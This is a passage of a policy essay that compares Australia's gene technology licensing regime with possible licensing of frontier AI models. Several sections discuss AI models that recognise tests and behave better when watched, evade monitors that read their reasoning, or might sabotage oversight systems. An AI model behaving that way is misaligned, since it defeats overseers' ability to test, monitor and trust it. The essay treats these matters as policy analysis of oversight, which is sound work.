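Oxitec then withdrew its application. The Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Consultation on the commercial release of a genetically modified (GM) mosquito strain* (2025), updated on 5 November, records that the Regulator made no decision and gives no reason for the withdrawal. Some respondents had supported the release, while others doubted that Queensland needed it or feared for the *Wolbachia* programme. The campaign group GMWatch credits public opposition, but it also reports that Oxitec had recently opened a factory in Brazil for *Wolbachia* mosquitoes,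 so the company may have had commercial reasons. Oxitec had also withdrawn an application in California in May 2023 before officials ruled on it, according to the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Research Authorization Application* (2023).

Applications for crops more often reach a final decision. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, reports in *Australia Approves Commercial Planting of GM Cotton* (2025) that the Regulator licensed the commercial release of a Bayer cotton in October 2025. The cotton has four genes for insect resistance and three for weedkiller tolerance.

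A plan for releasing a genetically modified organism can rely on limits instead of a finding that the organism is harmless everywhere, as in a field trial of canola that makes dairy proteins. The company, Miruku, proposed to start with at most one hectare in 2025 and expand to 20 sites of up to 15 hectares each in 2029. The total would not exceed 436 hectares, and none of the crop would become food or animal feed (ISAAA, *Australia's Gene Technology Regulator Invites Comments on GM Canola Field Trial*, 2025). Australia's Office of the Gene Technology Regulator (OGTR) consulted on the draft plan for six weeks. Its *DIR-215 Limited and controlled release of canola genetically modified* (2025) records support for the limits and the plan's conclusions, along with some requests for clarification. OGTR lists a trial of dairy-protein canola among the licences it issued in 2024–25.

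### Do public submissions change anything?

Submissions can change a plan. OGTR received at least ten from official bodies before drafting the mosquito plan. It corrected some legal terms in response and expanded the *Wolbachia* scenario after a committee raised the subject.

OGTR rejected other suggestions because the law did not let it consider them. Respondents asked whether the mosquitoes would work, whether their benefits outweighed their risks, and whether people would stop emptying the containers where mosquitoes breed. OGTR answered repeatedly that it does not weigh risks against benefits. Some of these answers did not address what the respondent had raised. For example, OGTR gave the same reply to a respondent who advised against releasing the mosquitoes in places where the species was not already present, although that advice concerned environmental risk.

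There is little evidence that the public changes decisions rather than documents. Kerry Ross (2007), in *Providing "thoughtful feedback"*, studied Australia's first application to release a GM food crop commercially, which OGTR considered in 2002 and 2003. Ross describes the government's statements in support of public participation as rhetorical. The campaign group Gene Ethics (2017) complained that OGTR ignored valid public input. The group's director later welcomed the mosquito withdrawal as a case where the Regulator had listened "for once", although the company ended the process.

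Consultation still gives companies a reason to prepare better data and regulators a reason to avoid careless arguments, because both know outsiders will read the assessment. But if people object to a release because they see no need for it or think it wrong, the official is not allowed to refuse it on those grounds.

### What stays outside public view

Public consultation is compulsory only for releases. At the same meeting in June 2025, the technical committee reviewed a contained-work plan for infecting six volunteers with a modified malaria parasite. It asked for clearer rules on where participants could travel, better evidence that drugs would clear the parasite, and more detail on how sensitive the blood tests were. The committee commented far more on this plan than on the mosquitoes, yet the law did not require OGTR to show the plan to the public. An AI law with the same rule would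 give the public no say over a developer's internal use of a new model.

The law also leaves benefits out of the licence decision. This prevents an applicant from excusing a danger by promising jobs or cheaper food, but it also meant OGTR could not consider whether the mosquitoes would prevent more harm from dengue than they might cause. A partial exception would make sense for AI. If a model helps defenders repair software before attackers can exploit it, the regulator should count that as a reduction in risk but still ignore the developer's revenue.

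The Gene Technology Ethics and Community Consultative Committee advises on ethics and communication with the public. The Regulator does not have to consult it on any licence, and the committee met once in 2024–25. It mostly works on general guidance, so the Regulator can license a release that raises a new ethical question without the committee's advice.

Applicants can also ask the Regulator to declare information commercially confidential. The technical committee and government agencies may still see it, but members of the public have to comment without it. An AI regulator would have to withhold more, because details of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker.

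### System cards, safety cases and outside tests

AI developers already publish risk assessments of a kind. A system card is a report on a model's abilities, its safeguards and the developer's tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. Some developers also let outsiders, such as the research organisation METR or government institutes, test a model before release.

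| | Who writes it | When the public sees it | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian release plan | The Regulator's office | Before the decision | A licence with binding conditions, or a refusal |
| System card | The developer | Usually on the day of release | Whatever the developer decides |
| Safety case | The developer | Often only in part, if at all | Depends on whether anyone else must accept it |
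| Outside evaluation | Independent testers | Often as a summary in the system card | Usually advice to the developer |

The biggest difference is timing. By the time a reader can find a serious gap in a system card, the public has already started using the model. Who writes the assessment also matters, though less than the table suggests, because OGTR relied on Oxitec's data for much of the mosquito plan. The best AI testers can run their own experiments on the product, which OGTR did not do in that case, but only with the access and time that the developer allows.

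Safety cases come closest to the Australian reasoning. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would prevent one, the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. OGTR's claim that modified females die young is an argument from inability, and the limits on the canola trial are controls. Gene regulators never need an argument from trustworthiness, because a canola plant cannot pretend to be safe while it is being watched.

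An AI regulator could follow Australia's sequence of writing the assessment, publishing a draft, hearing objections and then deciding. Thirty days of public comment on every model would take up a large part of some models' commercial lives. The regulator could instead consult the public on the standard scenarios and conditions for a class of models, and give each new model a shorter review by outside experts. Models with unfamiliar abilities would still go through the full process.

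### What could stand in for the parent organism?

A company that trains an existing model further has an obvious parent to compare it with. A frontier model trained from scratch has none, since its weights begin as random numbers. An assessor could choose among several substitutes:

- the developer's previous model, which probably shares much of the new one's data and design;
- the most capable model already in wide use, which shows what the release would add to the abilities people have now;
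- people working with a search engine and no AI at all.

Comparing a new model with the previous one helps testers find new behaviour. Comparing it with models already in use estimates the extra risk from one more release, but misses the total risk, which can grow in small steps as each release moves the baseline. Comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do without any AI estimates that total. A regulator should therefore require at least the last two comparisons.

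None of these substitutes gives the assurance that a comparison with ordinary canola does. Biologists know why a gene for drought tolerance is unlikely to make canola poisonous, but AI researchers can seldom explain why a larger model should lack a dangerous ability.

### Assessing a model with no fixed use

OGTR starts from possible harms rather than a list of uses, and works back through the events that could lead to them. The same approach would suit an assessment of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections.

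In a scenario where the harm is a deliberate epidemic, someone with basic training wants to make a dangerous virus, gets past Heron's safeguards, receives correct advice, obtains the materials, does the laboratory work and releases the virus. Testers can examine several of these steps. They could give one group of volunteers access to Heron and another only a search engine, set both a harmless task that needs similar skills, and compare how far each group gets. Other testers could try to get past the safeguards.

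The difficulty comes in judging likelihood. Mosquitoes do not search for water that contains tetracycline, so a rare event stays rare. An attacker keeps trying. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, and a person makes 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63%.

The OGTR could reasonably dismiss a scenario when one link in the causal chain looked very unlikely. An assessor of AI misuse can do this only if the link stays unlikely even after many determined attempts. Banning suspicious accounts might matter more than a small improvement in the filter, because it limits the number of attempts.

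Some scenarios do not require an attacker. Heron might sabotage the systems that monitor it, or carry out a long task in a harmful way that nobody intended. Whether each step in these scenarios occurs depends on how the model behaves when it has the opportunity, so the assessor has to rely on tests that create such opportunities artificially.

### When a model recognises the test

A crop does not detect that it is in a trial and change how it grows. Trial results can still mislead, as the OGTR recognised when it questioned whether findings from Brazil applied to Queensland.

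AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for the human comparison group. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than earlier models of knowing it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that it was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

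A good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model recognises the test, even though it may behave equally well in both settings. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. With 3,000 such trials, the limit is one failure in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 trials provide information about real use, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognises every trial, the result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use, however many trials the testers run.

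Testers have partial remedies. They can build tests from records of real work, which makes the tests harder to recognise. They can also interfere with the model's internal workings. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look better behaved than it was. Testers can also monitor the model in use. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to detect emissions tests, and researchers exposed the gap between test results and actual emissions by measuring cars on the road.

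This gives a licensing authority reason to rely less on the assessment before release and more on the conditions that apply afterwards. Clean test results could justify a limited release with close monitoring, but they should not justify removing controls that are there in case the model misbehaves.

### Can approval work without reliable tests?

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell doubt that approval regulation transfers easily to AI. Their paper, *An FDA for AI?* (2024), defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The Australian release licence fits this definition.

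They argue that the two parts support each other. Firms follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its permission, and they test more because the regulator demands more evidence than they would demand of themselves. A firm with future products to license also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

In their account, drug approval works because several conditions hold. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the firms that make it. It can see that tests are taking place, and it is hard for developers to bring a drug to market secretly. The tests are also informative. Doctors know that many drugs damage the liver, know how to measure the damage, and can run trials large enough to estimate how often it happens.

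Frontier AI fits these conditions badly. It is unclear whether the product is the weights, the weights with their safeguards, or a complete service with tools attached, and several companies may each control part of it. Nobody has a full list of possible harms or knows how likely each one is, and some risks can spread from one user or system to others. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply copying drug approval would suit AI poorly, though they think experience with other AI rules and better evaluation methods could remove some of the obstacles.

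Their own paper partly answers the problem of definition. They point out that the law helped create the categories of drug the FDA regulates. An AI law could likewise define the licensed product as a particular version of the weights, run with stated safeguards and tools. The definition would be somewhat arbitrary, but a regulator could apply it.

Supporters of approval can answer that good testing methods often develop because a regulator requires them. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the FDA's standards grew together with advances in pharmacology and experimental design. Stein and Dunlop, in *Safe Before Sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, had already argued for FDA-style oversight of the large models on which other AI products are built, with developers required to show that the models are safe. A government that waits for AI tests as good as clinical trials may be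 waiting for something that only a licensing system would produce. This argument has some force, but it does not show that the early decisions would be right.

A further reply is that the gene scheme has never had tests as good as those for drugs. OGTR assessed the mosquitoes from biology and from experience abroad, without any Australian trial or any estimate of the probability of harm. Approval can therefore work on weaker evidence than the FDA demands, provided that assessors understand the product well enough to judge which chains of events are plausible, as biologists usually do. Even so, the National Academies' *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017) warned that future products would probably differ substantially from earlier ones, and that regulators would have to check whether their existing methods were still sufficient.

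AI assessors have less of that understanding, so the Australian method would need the most change here. When OGTR finds no plausible route to harm, it rates the risk negligible. For a frontier model, the same finding might mean that the assessors had not thought of the route, or that the model had detected the tests and behaved differently. An AI regulator would need a separate grade for risks that nobody can yet estimate, and access to a model with that grade should be limited until there is better evidence.

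## Accredited organisations, inspection and penalties

Licence conditions reduce risk only if people follow them, and checking that they do takes staff. On 30 June 2025, OGTR had 54 employees to carry out inspections, write risk assessments and process applications for a scheme covering about 3,300 licences and notifiable dealings. It manages with so few people because the organisations that work with GMOs also do most of the checking.

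### Accreditation and biosafety committees

An organisation generally needs accreditation from the Regulator before it can carry out licensed work. The Regulator considers whether its governance, resources and internal processes are good enough to oversee GMOs, according to OGTR's *Organisation accreditation requirements*. Accreditation does not authorise any work. On 30 June 2025, 221 organisations were accredited. Slightly more than half were mainly publicly funded, such as universities and hospitals.

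The central requirement for accreditation is access to an institutional biosafety committee. Under OGTR's *Guidelines for Accreditation of Organisations* (2012), the members must together have the expertise to assess whatever the organisation is likely to send them, and at least one must be independent. Members must also have indemnity so that they do not personally pay for claims over their decisions. A small organisation can use another accredited organisation's committee with that organisation's permission.

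Notifiable low-risk dealings need no approval from outside the organisation before they start, so a committee that wrongly classifies a project as one could let it go ahead without the licence it needs.

Accreditation also gives the Regulator leverage. Most licences require the holder to stay accredited, so suspending a university's accreditation could stop all its licensed projects at once. The Regulator cancelled one accreditation in 2024–25.

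### Reports and inspections

The *Gene Technology Act 2000* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2016 compilation) makes reporting a condition of every licence. The holder must tell the Regulator about any new information on risks, any unintended effects, and any breach by a person the licence covers. A holder who was reckless about whether a breach had occurred is treated as having known about it. People working under the licence may also report directly to the Regulator, and nobody can sue them for losses their report causes.

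The OGTR received 98 reports of possible non-compliance in 2024–25 and assessed all of them. The number is hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that organisations were making more mistakes or reporting more of them.

Inspections provide a partial check on the reports. Inspectors may enter a licence holder's premises at any reasonable time without a warrant. They can search, take samples and copy records, including computer records, but can compel people to answer questions only after entering under a warrant.

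| | Total | Inspected in 2024–25 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial sites | 31 at the start of the year | 13 | 42% |
| Higher-containment facilities (PC3, PC4 and large-scale PC2) | 56 at the end of the year | 8 | 14% |
| Other certified facilities | 2,253 at the end of the year | 120 | 5% |

Higher-containment facilities get more attention than the table shows. OGTR generally certifies them for only three years and inspects them before renewal, which added another 19 visits. Of the 31 field trial sites, 23 had already finished their trials and were only being monitored for leftover plants. Inspectors visited 11 wheat sites, but only one of the 13 canola sites.

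Altogether, inspectors checked 128 certified facilities, or about one in 18. If they chose facilities at random each year, the chance that they would visit one with a fault lasting five years would be

1 − (1 − 128/2,309)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 25%.

When choosing which field sites and clinical trials to inspect, OGTR considers whether a crop is about to flower, how new the organism is, whether there has been a storm, and how experienced the licence holder is. Visits to facilities can be concentrated in a few places. OGTR's *Quarterly activities report for April* (2025) lists 22 facilities inspected in the second quarter of 2025, 19 of them at the University of Sydney.

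Choosing sites by risk is a sensible way to catch problems, but it makes the results a poor guide to compliance in general. OGTR found 87 faults in 18 certified facilities during the year, mostly in work practices or the condition of the building. Nobody can tell from this how common such faults are elsewhere. An AI regulator should therefore choose some sites at random, even though those inspections would find fewer problems on average.

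### Offences and penalties

It is a crime to deal with a GMO without authorisation or to breach a licence. The maximum penalty depends mainly on what the offender knew. For the most serious offences, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the conduct was unauthorised or breached the licence, or was reckless about it. The Act also has strict liability versions of these offences, which carry lower fines and do not require this proof. Prosecutors must still prove that someone charged with unlicensed work knew the organism was a GMO, and the defendant can plead an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts.

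An offence is aggravated if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage to people's health or safety or to the environment. Prosecutors must then prove that the offender intended the damage or was reckless about it, even for a strict liability offence.

The Act sets fines in penalty units. Each unit is worth A$364 for offences committed since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026).

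| Offence | Maximum penalty | Maximum if aggravated |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised dealing or breach of a licence, knowingly or recklessly | 2 years in prison or A$182,000 | 5 years in prison or A$728,000 |
| The same conduct under strict liability | A$18,200 | A$72,800 |
| Notifiable dealing that breaks the regulations, or breach of a condition on the GMO Register | A$18,200 | No separate maximum |
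| Failure to follow the Regulator's written direction | A$182,000 | A$728,000 |

These are the maximums for individuals. Under a general rule of Australian federal law, courts can fine a company up to five times as much, which is A$3.64 million for the most serious offences. Each day of a knowing or reckless licence breach also counts as a separate offence.

The Regulator can also act without prosecuting. It can order a licence holder in writing to fix a problem by a deadline and, if the holder does not, have the work done and recover the cost. It can also suspend or cancel a licence, normally after at least 30 days' notice, or immediately if there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental damage. Anyone harmed or threatened with harm by an offence may be able to ask the Federal Court for an injunction, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the Regulator.

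The government's draft amendments, in the Department of Health's *Gene Technology Act 2000* (2024), would double the maximum fine for knowingly working with a GMO without authorisation and raise the maximum prison term from two years to five. They would also make it an offence to breach a condition of accreditation; at present the Regulator can only suspend or cancel the accreditation. Breaching a licence would carry new civil penalties, which require no criminal conviction, of up to 500 penalty units, ten times the present strict liability fine. However, the draft would halve the maximum fine for an aggravated breach of a licence.

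### Two incidents and what followed

OGTR calls its inspectors' findings "non-compliances" and treats one as a licence breach only after an investigation has proved it. It opened no investigations in 2024–25, so none of that year's non-compliances formally became a breach.

The University of Queensland had a licence to study toxins from the Australian paralysis tick. People with no training in the licence conditions took GMOs out of storage and prepared them for disposal, and an outside contractor, also without this training, took them away and burned them. The university had stored some of the GMOs outside a certified facility without the required labels, and could not produce a record of their disposal. It reported all this itself, but later than the licence required.

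OGTR found no additional risk, because the staff had double-bagged the material and put it in locked bins, and the contractor had incinerated it. The university changed its procedures and made sure everyone working with the GMOs knew the conditions. OGTR recorded no penalty.

Monsanto was testing canola that tolerates the weedkiller dicamba. After the harvest, the company reported that eight leftover plants had flowered at one site. Its licence required it to destroy such plants before they flowered. Monsanto destroyed the eight before they set seed, and related crops within a kilometre had already finished flowering, so the inserted gene was unlikely to have spread. OGTR made Monsanto inspect the site more often, and allowed only senior staff whom OGTR had approved in writing to carry out the inspections.

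OGTR calls this approach "cooperative compliance". There is a strong case for it when inspectors see so few facilities each year, because organisations would report fewer mistakes if the regulator fined everyone who admitted one. But leniency works best when organisations face worse consequences for hiding a problem than for reporting it. The University of Queensland reported late, and OGTR excused the delay because nothing worse had happened. The university's staff had handled the material safely without knowing the conditions, which was partly luck. It would be better to treat prompt reports leniently and penalise late ones, whether or not there was any harm.

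### Can a committee check its own employer?

Most members of a biosafety committee work for the institution whose projects they review. If they reject or delay a project, they may cost a colleague a grant and their employer some income. If a single independent member objects, the others can easily outvote them.

The NIH, whose guidelines govern most American biosafety committees, requires each committee to have at least two members with no other connection to the institution. According to the NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009), members may not help review a project in which they have a personal or financial interest, except by providing information. The same document notes that many institutions count service on the committee towards promotion and tenure. This means the employer rewards its staff for serving on the committee that is supposed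 to check it.

An American institution can also have an outside organisation run its committee. NIH guidance (2011) requires officials from both to sign a document accepting the arrangement. Hiring outsiders reduces the awkwardness of judging colleagues, but a committee that charges for its services has a reason to keep its clients happy.

The American record gives some grounds for concern. The Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported in *Mandate for Failure* (2004) that many kept no proper minutes or seldom met. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis in a laboratory, and the university did not tell federal authorities for more than a year, until the same group obtained its internal records. The government then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and the university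 later paid $1 million. The university had broken separate federal rules on pathogens, not the NIH guidelines, but the case shows how self-reporting can fail when an institution fears the consequences. Since June 2025 the NIH has required institutions to publish their committees' minutes.

The Australian evidence is thinner and comes largely from OGTR. OGTR reviewed the preparations for licensed work at the universities of Melbourne and Tasmania and found them effective, although Melbourne had to correct several problems during the review. An audit of the University of Adelaide praised its new training and management oversight, but OGTR said it would keep monitoring the university until "this culture shift becomes embedded". In the year of the audit, an inspector found that the university had let someone work on a field trial without first getting a signed statement that the person understood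 the licence.

These reviews cover whole organisations and do not measure how often committees classify projects wrongly. OGTR could measure this error rate by reclassifying a random sample of notifiable dealings, or by sending the same test projects to several committees and comparing their answers. An AI regulator should measure it from the start, before companies have years of unchecked decisions to defend.

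### Safety committees at AI companies

Frontier developers already have internal bodies that resemble biosafety committees. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether safeguards were adequate and inform the board. Under California's SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, but the developer still writes the framework and can amend it.

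The conflict of interest is worse at AI companies than at universities because employees commonly hold shares, so a rule like the NIH's could disqualify almost everyone on the staff. Even a body with full legal authority may be unable to use it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. The board had complained about his candour but cited no particular safety decision, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a committee blocked a valuable model.

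Internal checks can also be weaker than a company realises. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that outside testers found gaps in the system OpenAI used in July 2026 to monitor its AI agents.

If the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, had to be accredited, its safety committee would need at least two outside members. The regulator could approve them for fixed terms that the company could not cut short, and let them send dissenting opinions straight to the regulator. The law should also protect them explicitly, since the Australian protection for people who report does not clearly cover a committee member who reviews a project but never handles the organism. Suitable members would be hard to find, because many people who understand frontier models work for a competitor or own shares in one.

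Accreditation would also bring a broader duty to report. California's duty applies to critical safety incidents, whereas an Australian licence holder must report any known breach, even a harmless one. Heron's developer would have to tell the regulator if monitoring failed for a weekend, if staff skipped a required test, or if the model showed an ability nobody had forecast. The regulator can learn from such reports before anything serious happens.

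Inspectors with a right of entry could then compare the reports with the company's own records. The Australian power to operate equipment and copy data would work fairly well at an AI company, but inspectors would also need the power, without a warrant, to run the model and interview staff in private. The interviews are needed because much of what matters about a training run may be known only to the people who worked on it.

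### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would test the model itself, whereas an Australian inspector visits a laboratory to check whether people are following the conditions. Both jobs are necessary because a company can ignore its security rules even if its model passes the tests, or build something dangerous while following every rule.

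Permanent inspection is more practical for AI than for gene technology because there are so few organisations to watch. OGTR has about one employee for every four accredited organisations. If there were six frontier developers, an office of the same size could assign nine people to each. They could follow a training run as it happened instead of reconstructing it months later from records the company had chosen to keep.

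A regulator that oversees only a few companies also depends on them more. Its staff would rely on those companies for access to the models and for much of their knowledge of the technology, and might hope to work for them later. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had examiners working inside large banks, and reported that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can be stationed at one power plant. An AI regulator should also rotate its evaluators, and restrict their later employment at companies they have inspected.

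Funding could make a regulator more dependent on the companies it regulates. In July 2026 OGTR said the government would move it in phases from full public funding to partial funding by users. If six AI developers paid equal shares of a regulator's budget, the regulator would lose a sixth of its budget by shutting one down. A levy should therefore go to the treasury, and the legislature should set the regulator's budget separately.

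Penalties would also need to change. The highest Australian fine for a single offence, A$3.64 million, is less than 1% of the revenue of the smallest developer that has to meet SB 53's main duties. Cancelling a licence, on the other hand, may be too severe. If one university loses its accreditation, Australian research continues elsewhere, but closing one of six frontier developers could cut off hospitals, businesses and government departments that rely on its models. The company would know that officials were reluctant to do this.

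OGTR's treatment of Monsanto suggests a more credible kind of sanction, because the regulator restricted how the company worked without ending the trial. An AI regulator could stop a developer from starting new training runs, or reduce the number of copies of its models it may use for research, while existing customers kept their service. The regulator could impose such a restriction within days of a serious or concealed breach and lift it once inspectors confirmed that the company had fixed the problem.

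## What licensing cost, what it delayed and what it prevented

The Australian government has funded OGTR since the scheme began, so the main burdens on applicants have been waiting for decisions and producing the data that assessors want. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the licences, so it is harder to judge whether they were worth these burdens than to measure the waiting time.

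### Waiting for a decision

The regulations give the Regulator a maximum number of working days for each kind of licence, and OGTR lists these limits in its annual report for 2024–25. The figures in months below assume 250 working days a year.

| Licence | Limit in working days | Approximate months | Anthropic models launched in that time, at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained work | 90 | 4.3 | 5 |
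| Trial outside containment, no significant risk | 150 | 7.2 | 9 |
| Trial outside containment, significant risk | 170 | 8.2 | 10 |
| Commercial release | 255 | 12.2 | 15 |

Time doesn't count towards the limit while the Regulator is waiting for information it has requested and cannot continue without. If an applicant spends three months on an extra feeding study, the wait grows by three months, but those months don't count. OGTR met the limits for every licence it issued in 2024–25 and for at least 98% of all applications, but those figures don't tell applicants how long they will wait. Officials could also meet almost any deadline by asking another question, so an AI regulator should publish the full time from application to decision.

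The last column uses launch dates from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The company launched 11 models between 5 February and 7 October 2026, an average of one every 24 days. Several were smaller or cheaper versions, and only five were flagships, meaning Anthropic's most capable generally available model at launch. The flagships ran from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Claude Fable 5.1 in September and came 52 days apart on average. Even at that slower rate, Anthropic could launch seven flagships while the Regulator considered one commercial release. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted flagships from seven developers and found an average of 8 days between launches in the first half of 2026, down from 38 days in 2023.

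Customers switch models almost as quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a half-life of six weeks for AI models, based on data from the software hosting company Vercel. If a model's traffic halves every six weeks, it will lose about 88% of that traffic in 90 working days and more than 99% in 255. If one developer waited a year for permission while its rivals did not, few people would still want its model by the time it could be sold. If every developer waited a year, customers would still want the models but would always be using older ones.

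Slow decisions need not reduce the number of models that reach the market. A regulator that took a year over each model could still approve one every 24 days if it had enough staff to assess many at once. The larger problem is that each stage has its own time limit, and these add up. Suppose Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, needed contained-work licences for training and for internal use, then licences for a trial and a commercial release. The four time limits total 585 working days, or 28 months, not counting the training run or the trial itself. By then, if the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months, another developer could match Heron with about an eleventh of the computation.

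Australia's limits are therefore unusable for frontier AI as they stand. The 30 business days proposed for its new permits would be tolerable for many models, particularly if testing began during training. Companies also partly choose how quickly they release models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry in August 2026 to a motor race under a caution flag, although the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Anthropic let 84 days pass between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the longest gap between consecutive releases of its five flagships.

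### Why so few applications fail

OGTR gives the outcome of every licence application from the start of the scheme to 30 June 2025.

| | Received | Approved | Withdrawn | Not approved | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release licence | 214 | 188 | 19 | 7 | 5 |
| Contained-work licence | 734 | 585 | 119 | 3 | 7 |

Excluding withdrawn and pending applications, the Regulator approved 96% of applications for releases and 99.5% of those for contained work. The OGTR's "not approved" category includes applications that it stopped considering or never considered, so outright refusals may be even rarer. In 2024–25, the Regulator refused one application across all types.

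The rows do not add up exactly. The outcomes for releases total 219, five more than the number of applications OGTR received, possibly because the first column leaves out the five pending applications. The outcomes for contained work total 714, 20 fewer than the number received, and there is no explanation in the notes. Even if all 20 were refusals, the approval rate for contained work would still be 96%.

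One innocent explanation is that weak applications rarely reach the Regulator. A biosafety committee has to review each one first, and OGTR publishes its guidelines and past assessments, so applicants can see what is likely to fail. Licensing can therefore change what people propose even if the Regulator refuses no one.

Some applicants may also have withdrawn because they expected a refusal. Applicants withdrew about one in six of the contained-work applications that are no longer pending, and one in eleven of the release applications. Some of these projects had probably lost their funding or turned out not to need a licence. Counting every withdrawal as a refusal would lower the success rates to 83% for contained work and 88% for releases, which are still high.

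Under the Act, the Regulator considers whether licence conditions can manage the risks, which gives it another reason to approve applications. An official who worries about pollen can require a wider gap around the field instead of refusing the trial. Anthropic made a similar choice for itself when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It wrote that it wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could, even if the safeguards were too broad, so it had an older model answer most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

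A lenient regulator would produce similar figures. To find out whether the regulator was lenient or the applications were good, someone would need to have independent assessors review a sample of old applications, or follow the released organisms closely enough to find mistakes. An AI regulator should record why applicants withdrew and what successful applicants changed before approval. It should not set a target refusal rate, because a target would encourage officials to reject harmless models and companies to submit hopeless ones.

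### What approval costs, and who can pay

The argument that gene technology rules cost too much applies more to Europe and the world market than to Australia. In a 2025 opinion article, *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth put the global regulatory cost of a single "event" at more than US$100 million. An event is a particular insertion of DNA into a crop, and developers usually need approval for it in each country that grows or imports the crop.

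That figure is too high for regulation alone. It comes from a 2022 survey of large seed companies by the consultancy AgbioInvestor, which estimated the whole cost of discovering, developing and authorising a new trait at US$115 million, including about US$43 million for regulation. The industry association CropLife International commissioned the survey, and the companies had a reason to give high estimates. Still, US$43 million is far more than a university or a small seed company can usually spend on one crop.

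The market is concentrated. According to Lubieniechi and colleagues, multinational companies developed about 90% of the modified crops approved in Argentina and 89% of those approved in Canada. Only one of the 147 Canadian applications came from public breeders. In 2019, canola, maize, cotton and soy covered more than 98% of the land planted with modified crops worldwide. A fixed cost of tens of millions is easier to recover from a crop planted on millions of hectares than from a local variety of cassava.

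Argentina provides some evidence that regulation caused part of the concentration. Since 2015 it has treated many gene-edited organisms as conventional if they contain no new combination of genetic material. Local small firms and public institutions accounted for 59% of products made with the newer techniques, compared with 8% of the older modified crops. Multinationals accounted for 9% of the newer products and 90% of the older crops. But gene editing is also cheaper and easier than the older methods, and developers who had asked only about a product's legal status had not necessarily brought it to market. The change in the rules probably explains some of the difference, but these figures cannot show how much.

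Approval has been even harder to get for modified farm animals. Scientists reported the first in 1985, yet by late 2024 regulators around the world had approved only two for food: a fast-growing salmon and a pig for people with a meat allergy. In Norway, researchers edited salmon to be sterile so that escaped farm fish could not interbreed with wild ones. Lubieniechi and colleagues report that raising the edited salmon's offspring in sea pens was considered too risky, in case some escaped. Escaped farmed salmon are already breeding with wild ones, so caution about the edited fish delayed a possible remedy for an existing harm.

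Lubieniechi and colleagues ask for fixed deadlines so that investors can predict when decisions will come. Australia has had deadlines from the start, but the clock can be stopped, so decision dates are less predictable than they look.

### Delay for political reasons

Some of the longest delays had little to do with risk assessment. When the EU decides whether farmers may grow a modified crop, its food safety authority assesses the crop and the member states then vote. Approval requires 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. States with just over 35% of the population can therefore prevent a majority, and abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If the states reach no majority either way, the decision goes to the European Commission, which has often been slow to make it.

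The EU has approved one modified crop for cultivation since 2000, a potato that spent 13 years in the approval process. Its developer, BASF, withdrew it after two years of limited production. Since 2015 member states have been able to opt out of growing an approved crop without giving scientific reasons, and 15 did so, along with several regions.

In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay with its earlier moratorium, but it did not decide whether modified crops were safe. Lubieniechi and colleagues overstate this ruling when they write that the WTO found the moratorium illegal and saw no evidence for the EU's claims of risk. They were also too pessimistic about gene editing, predicting that Europe would have no clear rules for most of the decade. The EU adopted its new regulation on edited plants the year after their article appeared.

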